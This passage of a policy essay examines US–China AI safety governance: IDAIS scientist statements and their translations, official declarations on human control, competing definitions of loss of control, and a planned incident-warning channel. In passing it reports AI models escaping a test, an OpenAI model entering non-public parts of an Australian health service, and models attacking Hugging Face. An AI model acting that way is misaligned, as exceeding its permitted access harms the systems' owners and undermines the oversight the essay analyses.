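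Some of the proposed defences use the same methods as censorship. The signatories want developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge from training data, train models to refuse requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, check the identity of some users and monitor them for misuse. Chinese companies already do some of this for political reasons. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese standard under which companies were to suspend a user who entered "illegal, unhealthy information" three times in a row or five times in a day. Shared research on detecting people who want to build weapons could also make this political monitoring more accurate.

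Other proposals carry less risk of this because they don't require a view on what a chatbot may discuss. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments could strengthen hospitals and power grids against attack. The signatories also want a legal agreement to test models with dangerous cyber abilities before release and to delay their release if necessary.

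### The Chinese and English versions

The English and Chinese versions of the statements don't always match. The Oxford statement has "appropriate norms and values" in English and 社会规范与价值观, "social norms and values", in Chinese. A reader of the English might ask who decides what is appropriate. The Chinese wording suggests that society already has norms and that the system should follow them, which a regulator in Beijing could easily connect with the core socialist values. But the Chinese wording isn't the official phrase for those values, and translators often swap one vague adjective for another.

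The English and Chinese versions also differ in how they describe aligned AI. In English, the Oxford signatories warn that "even aligned AI systems" could weaken existing institutions, without specifying whom the systems are aligned with. The Chinese version refers to systems aligned with humanity (与人类对齐). An AI that faithfully served a general planning a coup would fit the English description but hardly the Chinese one.

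The Shanghai statement's wording on alignment is more encouraging. In its Chinese title, on IDAIS's page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the scientists promise 对齐与人类控制 ("alignment and human control") of advanced AI. They used 对齐 (*duìqí*) alone, not the more ambiguous 价值对齐 ("value alignment"), and named human control separately.

The title leaves out values, but the organisers' English summary describes systems that remain controllable and "aligned with human intentions and values". This is not a mistranslation, since a title and a summary are different kinds of text. It does show that Chinese scientists can leave "value" out of the term when they want to discuss control, and that it may be Westerners who add it back.

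In the London declaration, the English and Chinese versions differ on what states would have to do. The original English version recommends that states "commit to prevention efforts", while the Chinese has them commit to working together (共同努力) to prevent the threats. In the terms used earlier, two governments could satisfy the English sentence by coordination, each protecting its own networks, but the Chinese sentence is closer to collaboration. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) uses the phrase "coordinated prevention efforts". The English version also calls for coordinated action elsewhere in the text, so the gap is smaller than these sentences suggest.

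The English and Chinese versions of a footnote are harder to reconcile. In English, "non-state actors" include criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that could misuse AI. In Chinese, they are actors without government authorisation. A private hacking company working for a state fits the English definition but not the Chinese one. The US has long accused China of using such companies, so lawyers drafting a treaty would notice the difference.

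### Who signed

The same Chinese names recur among the signatories. IDAIS lists who signed at the first four dialogues, and the research organisation FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* adds Ya-Qin Zhang for Venice.

| Signatory | Position | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean at Tsinghua | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
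| Ya-Qin Zhang | Professor at Tsinghua | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | Dean at Tsinghua | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HongJiang Zhang | Founding chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also signed in London. Chinese participation has grown since the series began. Four of the 19 Oxford signatories worked at Chinese institutions, compared with 15 of the 32 at Shanghai. Yang Yaodong, whose group at Peking University developed the Safe RLHF method, signed in both Beijing and Venice.

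Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing red lines as individuals, so their companies promised nothing. Two years later CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working cyberattacks. Zhang's signature therefore did not ensure that Zhipu's models would be cautious, though this isn't quite a breach of the fourth red line, which concerns attacks that a model carries out by itself.

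Signatories may also have different reasons for agreeing. Zeng, in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, proposes red lines for humans as well as for AI, including one against giving up meaningful human control. But Zeng also asks in the same slides whether human control is itself bringing catastrophe. Wasil and Durgin quote Zeng as saying that the main obstacle to peaceful coexistence is humans, who treat other forms of life badly. A security official who only wants machines to obey could sign the same five lines. Their agreement would be what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, which can last but may break down over cases the text doesn't cover.

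### What a signature proves

The signatures show that experts from both countries can agree on a substantial text about control. That was not obvious in advance, and it counts against the view that the subject is too political to discuss. But the organisers invite people who already take extreme risks seriously, and even some of those people do not sign. Tsinghua AIR reports that more than twenty experts attended the Oxford meeting but only some signed. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, was a prominent participant in the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory. There may be a mundane explanation, but attendance alone does not establish agreement with the text.

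The study by Wasil and Durgin, who collected public statements on advanced AI by experts and policymakers in both countries, has the same selection problem. For China, they first searched for the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to find more keywords, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to academics at institutions that advise the government. Durgin translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they relied mainly on policymakers and on testimony to Congress.

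Chinese and American warnings about AI closely resemble each other. Researchers at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent, would by default be catastrophic. Under a Chinese standard, companies should be careful with models that can deceive humans or replicate themselves. In the United States, Yoshua Bengio warned a Senate committee about losing control of AI, and Congressman Don Beyer argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore.

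Wasil and Durgin also found that the Chinese material treats content that violates core socialist values as a safety risk, while the American material has nothing comparable. This difference matters for the separation claim. One Chinese scientist, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, wanted people around the world to clarify together what it means to be moral, which the separation claim is supposed to make unnecessary.

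The study shows that such concerns exist in both countries, but it can't show how common they are. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so they would have found some even if most Chinese experts thought loss of control was science fiction. They don't describe their search as systematic, they had no access to private discussions, and their material dates from 2024 or earlier. They describe the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a more recent collection of statements, but MIRI, an American institute that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, was openly looking for encouraging ones.

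The evidence is better for a connection between the Chinese signatories and their government. Fu was a vice foreign minister, Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and Wei and Hu work for a think tank with ties to the industry ministry. After the Beijing dialogue, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, also by FAR.AI, Zhang claims that many governments, including China's, have drawn on IDAIS statements in making policy. Neither report is impartial, because Zhang helped found IDAIS and its organisers published the officials' praise.

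Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement. Its *Special Edition* (2025) describes several meetings around that dialogue. Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body. Hinton also told a vice minister of science that AI must stay under human control. The official accounts of both meetings mention safety, but not which risks the participants discussed.

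Another expert, Zheng Nanning, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later, at a conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control. The briefing is probably the most direct sign that this worry has reached the top of the Party, although nobody outside knows whether Zheng mentioned it there. Zheng isn't among the signatories of the first four dialogues, so the briefing is evidence that Chinese leaders listen to someone with similar fears, not that they listen to the signatories.

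The Chinese government has also supported the China AI Safety and Development Association, in which the signatories take part and which presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI. In July 2025, at a session in which Yao and Xue also took part, an official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the association's founders had government support.

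How much should all this change one's view of Beijing? Suppose that a well-connected Chinese adviser would sign a statement on control with probability 0.8 if the leadership favoured cooperation, 0.6 if it had no view and 0.05 if it was opposed. An observer who began by thinking these three equally likely would put them, after seeing the signature, at

0.8 / 1.45 ≈ 55%, 0.6 / 1.45 ≈ 41% and 0.05 / 1.45 ≈ 3%

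These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A signature nearly rules out opposition from the Party, because few people in such positions would publicly defy it. But a signature does little to show whether the Party supports the statement or is indifferent to it.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines for self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research, among other dangers. Two of the laboratory's researchers, Lu Chaochao and Fu Jie, signed the Shanghai statement the same month. A follow-up report gives the results of testing 18 models against the red lines. These tests cost money, so they are more informative than a signature, and an American laboratory could repeat them. The framework also covers persuasion and manipulation, where the two countries would have to discuss which messages they consider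 harmful.

The American signatories have weaker links to government than the Chinese ones. Most are academics or leaders of non-profits, and the lists up to 2025 include no serving federal official, so a Chinese official could fairly ask whom they represent.

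## What governments mean by human control in international declarations

Chinese diplomats were talking about control of AI before most of the scientists' joint statements appeared. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", a remark that MIRI includes in its collection. This is a plain description of control alignment, but Chinese officials have since used "control" for several other things too, some of which have little to do with stopping an AI system. Their declarations show what the government will endorse publicly, which scientists' signatures cannot show, but they are poor evidence of what it would concede in a negotiation.

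### Control and sovereignty in the Chinese texts

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023), which Xi proposed that October, makes the organisations that develop AI responsible for keeping it under human control. This duty appears in a passage on testing and levels of risk, next to demands that systems be explainable, predictable and traceable. "Control" has a technical meaning here, and the passage contains nothing about culture or politics.

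The ministry makes its political demands in other clauses. It wants suppliers of AI products to respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order", and opposes "drawing ideological lines" to stop countries from developing AI. Much of this resembles the second half of the separation claim, that each state should decide content for itself. If suppliers obeyed local law everywhere, an American chatbot sold in China would avoid discussing Tiananmen, and DeepSeek would follow American law in the United States. The clause on public opinion goes further, because Beijing could invoke it against a foreign model never sold in China.

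The ministry also asks countries to align AI development with "humanity's common values", which it lists as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. Both governments could endorse that list, but only because it doesn't define democracy or freedom.

Two years later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed respect for national sovereignty and "safety and controllability" together as principles. It does not use the phrase "under human control" or mention loss of control. The omission probably means little, because on the day the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang said that AI should be "harnessed and controlled by humanity" (translated by Geopolitechs, 2025). The plan's one practical idea for joint work on control is to create platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, which is close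 to what the scientists at Venice had asked for. But the ministry proposes these platforms as a way for leading AI countries to help developing ones, and does not mention using them with the United States.

In a July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "always under human control". In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but Chinese officials regularly complain about American export controls in these terms.

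Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees the speech as a sign that the two governments are converging on AI safety. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, cites it alongside an order and a memorandum that Trump issued in June. But Xiao writes that those documents place AI safety "firmly within a national security framework", which Xi was warning against stretching too far. Although both presidents consider AI safety important, they disagree about how much national security can justify.

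Xi also said that AI should not erode the "uniqueness of cultures of different countries" and that countries should "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". These goals are hard to combine, because protecting unique cultures means letting each state decide on content, while common values would require some shared standard for it. The separation claim is compatible with common values only if nobody tries to enforce them.

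The conference's closing document keeps control and culture further apart. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists human control seventh of fifteen points and respect for different "social systems" last. Between them, it calls for AI agents to have clearly defined authority, limits on their behaviour and traceable actions, which American engineers would readily accept. However, the statement does not bind any of the governments that attended. An ethics plan released at the same conference, described in CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), again calls on countries to develop governance suited to their national circumstances.

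### What Xi meant by losing control

Near the end of the speech, Xi said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Specialists disagreed about this sentence in comments that DigiChina, a Stanford University project, collected for its *Forum* after the conference. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, calls it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi had raised the danger with the Politburo in January, but in a discussion of future technologies in general. Xi's word, 失控 (*shīkòng*, "loss of control"), is also narrower than the usual 可控 (*kěkòng*, "controllable"), which Chinese officials have used for years. Arcesati notes that *kěkòng* can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

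Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders are worried about alignment as safety researchers use the term. Xi did distinguish "inherent" risks of AI from "secondary" ones, which might mean he was thinking of flaws in the models themselves. As evidence against this reading, Arcesati cites an essay published just before the speech in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal.

It was probably an essay dated 15 July, two days before the speech, under the pen name Wen Ping. In *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a tool of humans"), Wen (2026) fears that people will give up independent judgment and submit to algorithms. Wen also worries that workers might become appendages of data labelling, and that machines might decide who gets information, resources and opportunities while the public can neither understand nor question them. The essay draws on Marx, Confucius and a cook in the *Zhuangzi*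 who carves an ox, but never mentions a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself or resists being turned off.

A perfectly obedient model could bring about everything Wen fears. Wen's concern is closer to the gradual handover of decisions that Bengio and colleagues set aside. Wen's remedies include ethics reviews and building a "people-centered value orientation" into every stage of development. If Xi understands control in this way, an agreement about control could hardly leave out values. Wen blames "Western instrumental rationalism", but the complaint would also apply to any state that governs people through algorithms they cannot question.

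Other Chinese commentators also mix control and values. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), Zhu Konglin explained Xi's question about living with thinking machines as a 价值红线, a "value red line", under which AI must always serve people and never dominate them. Although Zhu used the word "value", this is a demand about control that nearly any government would accept. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, quoted in China Daily, wrote that China's 2025 safety framework had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Wang described its purpose as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An American negotiator would readily agree on survival but would ask what "social stability" included.

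MIRI offers the most hopeful reading. It puts Xi's sentence alongside Zhang Jun's stop button and a warning by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. These quotations show that senior officials have publicly worried about AI for three years, and Zhang was talking about control in the technical sense. But MIRI stops quoting Xi's passage on human control just before its sentence on national security, so readers don't see that Xi was also making a complaint.

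Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, explains the change of tone without assuming that Xi has adopted the safety researchers' theories. Lu writes in the DigiChina forum that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, Lu argues, China needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The shift had begun at least a week before the conference. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) reports a sharper tone in a speech of 8 July, in which Xi told scientists that AI was increasingly a "double-edged sword".

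*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official summary of the Shanghai speech by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps "always under human control" but leaves out the sentence on loss of control. The ministry was probably shortening the speech rather than retreating from that sentence, since it also cut the line about the uniqueness of cultures, which Beijing has no reason to disown.

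The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that highly advanced AI could escape control, but ranks this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks escape is unlikely soon. Chinese officials may therefore understand the technical danger and still not consider it urgent.

### Two definitions of loss of control

Experts from the two countries have compared their definitions in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run since 2019. Each side writes its own glossary to show the other what it means by its terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American experts have since extended, defines loss of control as a context in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee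 an AI system". Possible causes include misalignment, deception and self-replication.

Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese literature has no established definition of loss of control. It proposes that a system is out of control if it fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives, *or* if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The oversight condition nearly matches the American definition, but the condition about objectives is much broader. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to decline questions about Tiananmen and it answers one anyway. This censorship failure could count as a loss of control under the Chinese definition because the chatbot did not follow its intended objective, even if the developer can switch it off at any moment. It probably wouldn't count under the American one. Nothing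 suggests that the glossary's definition was written with censorship in mind.

The countermeasures in the Chinese glossary, many taken from China's 2025 safety framework, mix control and content more openly. They include value alignment (价值对齐) and filters that keep a model's output controllable and compliant. The glossary also classes terrorists' use of AI to learn about nuclear or biological weapons as loss of control, which a Western researcher would call misuse. But it also quotes the framework's description of a system that acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. Official Chinese guidance therefore includes the technical meaning among several others.

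The Chinese glossary, written by a scholar of military law, suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding whether a state is responsible for an armed group. A state has *overall control* if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. It has *effective control* of particular acts only if it gave direct orders for them. The glossary proposes putting an AI system in the place of the armed group. On that analogy, OpenAI arguably had overall control of the models that attacked Hugging Face, because it set up the exercise, but not effective control of the attack, which it did not order. The tests establish who is responsible, but not whether anyone could have stopped the machine. However, lawyers from both countries already know them, and nobody needs a view on free speech to apply them.

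### Who joined which text

The United States and China have rarely refused the same text.

| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
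| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | February 2026 | Declined to back it | Backed it |
| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | Did not sign | Signed |

The Bletchley Declaration, issued at the first AI safety summit, held in Britain, is the best precedent for a joint text on control. It lists unintended problems of control and of alignment with human intent among the sources of serious risk, and the United States and China both accepted that wording. The two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI are weaker evidence. The United States led the first and China the second, and each let the other's pass, but such resolutions are not binding and these two dealt mainly with international development.

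The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more specific about control. It recognises that a model might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. These behaviours are close to the red lines that the scientists had agreed in Beijing two months before. The ministers also planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to have their AI safety institutes share evaluation data.

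The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that Chinese officials attended the Seoul summit and joined the discussions on safety, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirms that China was not part of the agreement. The Seoul statement describes loss of control in more detail than any other government-negotiated text in the table, so China's absence from it is the most important gap in the record for the separation claim.

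### Why each country stayed out

Neither the UK government nor MLex gives China's reason for not signing at Seoul. The ministers' references to international human rights law and "our shared values" are one possible reason, but they seem unlikely to have kept China out on their own. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda signed the same text, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which also mentions human rights.

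Institutional rivalry is a more plausible explanation. Seven months before the Seoul summit, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had opposed "exclusive groups" in its Initiative and called for discussions within the United Nations on an international institution. The Seoul statement relied on a network of AI safety institutes, and China had no equivalent institute until 2025. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS argues that whoever defines the risks of AI gains "a new form of power" by turning a preferred definition into unquestioned scientific consensus. The essay does not speak for the government, but it suggests why Beijing might share a concern about deceptive models and still refuse thresholds drawn up at a summit that Britain and South Korea chaired. One Chinese company, Zhipu, was among the 16 companies that made separate safety commitments at Seoul, which is weak evidence that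 Beijing had no deep objection to the subject.

The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under President Biden, and its refusals all date from Trump's second term. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry and said American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines all the possible motives for refusing, accusing international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and of letting Chinese companies shape standards for surveillance. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

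A dislike of global rules does not obviously explain why the United States refused to back the 2026 safety report, which assesses evidence and imposes no rules. The United States had backed the first edition a year earlier. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), an opinion piece from Equitable Futures, quotes Bengio as saying that the United States commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. The piece attributes the refusal to a wish to avoid any constraint on American companies. *TIME*, which broke the story, found it unclear whether Washington objected to the contents or was withdrawing from international cooperation generally, and the evidence does not support a firmer conclusion. China's backing is also informative because the report describes deception and loss of control in the technical sense that Arcesati doubts Chinese leaders have in mind.

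The administration still takes part in some international forums. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) describes the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July 2026. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and "liberty-preserving deployment". The administration's dislike of rules extends to domestic policy, where Trump's June order rules out mandatory licensing. But the United States does sign international texts that suit it. At a June summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, 34 other nations joined it in a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

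No government is on record as refusing a text because it disagreed with keeping AI under control, which is encouraging for the separation claim. But removing every reference to values would probably not have won China's signature on the Seoul statement, and might not have won America's on the Paris statement. Both governments also care about who convenes the meeting, and the Trump administration cares whether rules might follow. Agreeing to leave values aside would not address these concerns.

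### China's own organisation

Premier Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. According to DW, the signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 12 Asian and 10 African states. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and any country may join.

The organisation aims to help developing countries build, use and govern AI. Its founding principles, as Jiemian reproduces them, include equality, multilateralism and respect for "the sovereignty of countries and the diversity of civilizations". Neither its stated aims nor its principles mention human control. This may reflect what its members want. Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations for the UN dialogue, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety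 first.

Li proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, so it can't have started as China's response to Pax Silica, although Xiao writes that some people in Washington interpret it that way. The two now compete. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. Schaefer thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations but wants to see a broader range of countries sign up. Some governments see no need to choose. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and three weeks later its president spoke at the opening of the Shanghai conference.

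In theory, WAICO's respect for sovereignty would let each member decide what its own models may say. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would apply the principle evenly and gives Taiwan as an example. To depend less on Chinese models and data, Taiwan is developing a language model that uses traditional characters and is trained on its own government's data and the languages of its ethnic minorities. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, despite its calls for respect for other cultures. A rule that lets each state decide on content works only if the parties agree on which places are states, and the two governments disagree about Taiwan.

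## What the US–China government talks have produced

Bilateral talks are a harder test of the separation claim than multilateral declarations, because American and Chinese officials have to agree with each other on what they will do about AI. A government that signs a declaration with thirty others promises very little to any one of them. American and Chinese officials held one session on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and another during trade talks in September 2026. The two countries' presidents have met at least four times since late 2024 with AI on the agenda.

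The talks have produced six public commitments, but for three of them the only evidence of Chinese agreement comes from American officials.

| Commitment | Date | Who reported it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Both | Whether AI may advise on the decision |
| A regular AI dialogue | September 2026 | Both | Who takes part and what they discuss |
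| A channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Both | What counts as an incident and what follows a warning |
| The name "super intelligence" | September 2026 | United States | Whether it covers all AI |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November 2026 | United States | What the minimum is |
| Human involvement in military decisions | November 2026 | United States | Which decisions, and what involvement means |

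### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held the first meeting on AI risk in Geneva the following May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the Cyberspace Administration, which audits chatbots' answers about Tiananmen.

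The two governments published separate summaries, both reporting an exchange of views on the risks of AI and how each country manages them. The White House also said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for global rules. The White House did not explain what it meant by "misuse". It could have meant surveillance and censorship, which would make this a complaint about values, but it could equally have meant cyberattacks. No second session followed before Biden left office. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that former American officials are among those sceptical of official dialogue on AI, and calls the scepticism appropriate.

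Biden and Xi agreed at their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this, and it remains their only confirmed substantive agreement on AI control. News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) reports that neither side had given further details by May 2026.

The nuclear understanding fits the separation claim well because it concerns one decision, each country knows who makes that decision, and neither president had to consider the other's views on free speech. Each country also gave up little by agreeing, since no leader wants software to start a nuclear war without human approval. But the understanding covers only the final decision. If an AI system misread radar data and reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to respond might order a strike. This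 would not break the agreement, because a human made the decision, even though the system's error caused the war.

### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the threat of AI-enabled hacking gave officials a more immediate reason to talk. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that the company had restricted access to it, leaving China out of the early preview. The journalist Laurie Chen reported before the summit that this had raised fears of attacks on Chinese software and financial systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was warning that attackers could use AI against American banks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Analysts in The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* said both presidents were worried about hacking and biological weapons. One of them, Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University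 of Hong Kong, also saw a shared concern that the AI race might create an "out of control" scenario.

Most of these fears are about people using AI as a weapon. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) also mentions a common interest in keeping "rogue systems" from escaping, which is closer to control alignment. But it expresses doubt that either country would trust the other to follow any rules.

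Chen reports that China had proposed a formal AI dialogue led by Bessent and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister. Diplomats and national security officials had led the Geneva talks, so the proposal would have moved AI talks to the officials who negotiate tariffs. In Beijing the presidents agreed to create a trade council, but officials did not hold an AI session under the trade mechanism until September.

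In July, Asia Times expected the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property to dominate the September summit in Washington. Intellectual property is an American commercial complaint, and a Chinese official discussing both subjects at once could easily have suspected that the concern about risks was a pretext.

The September session took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, held in New York and Washington on 20–23 September, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026). In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson calls the session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism. The spokesperson described the talks on tariffs and the new councils in some detail but did not say what the officials had discussed on AI. The two governments have now begun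 an AI dialogue twice, since Chinese officials had also called the Geneva session a first meeting.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House published its list of outcomes on Friday 25 September, and Beijing published its own the next day. The sections on AI are nearly identical, except that they use different names for the technology. Both governments also said they plan to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details".

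Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The name could affect what the dialogue covers. If it means only the most advanced systems, the dialogue is mostly about models that could cause catastrophes, and everyday chatbots fall outside it. If it is just Trump's word for all AI, the dialogue could cover anything from runaway agents to deepfakes. Beijing has not adopted the name. In its Chinese-language report on the November summit, Xinhua used 超级智能 ("super intelligence") only when summarising Trump's remarks, and 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") for Xi's.

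The two governments also give slightly different dates for the next exchange. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the White House as promising it "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". A meeting in October would therefore fit only the American wording.

### What would count as an incident

The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to a working arrangement on control. Bessent said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what the other side should do after a warning. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche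 worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

Suppose an American model escapes from a test and enters a Chinese bank's network. Let q be the probability that Beijing takes this for a deliberate attack if it hears nothing, and q′ the probability if Washington warns it. Let H be the harm that such a mistake would do to the United States, and r the cost of revealing what the model can do. If Washington considers only these factors, it should send the warning when

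(q − q′) × H > r

If H is 100 and r is 5, a warning that cuts the probability from 30% to 10% has a benefit of 20. That is more than r, so Washington should send it. If Beijing suspects that warnings are a cover for real attacks, the probability might fall only to 28%. The benefit is then 2, which is less than r, so Washington should stay silent. The channel is therefore worth little unless each side expects the other to believe its warnings.

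The calculation also suggests which incidents would go unreported. If a model gets around its restrictions but never leaves an American laboratory, Beijing will probably not notice, so q is close to zero and Washington gains nothing by reporting the incident. Yet researchers might learn more about control from such near misses than from a crisis.

The inequality doesn't depend on what either government thinks a chatbot should be allowed to say, so the channel is a promising case for the separation claim. The difficulty is defining an incident. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would probably have wanted a warning, while Washington might have considered the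 intrusion too minor to report.

The most detailed public account of what Beijing may want comes from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue") reports that time was short in September, according to someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. It proposes that they first agree on how to grade risks, including which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and with what penalty for not reporting. The article uses the words for loss of control (失控) and escape (逃逸) in the technical sense. This is some evidence against the suspicion that Chinese officials use "control" mainly in a political sense,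 though the article comes from a media account rather than the negotiators.

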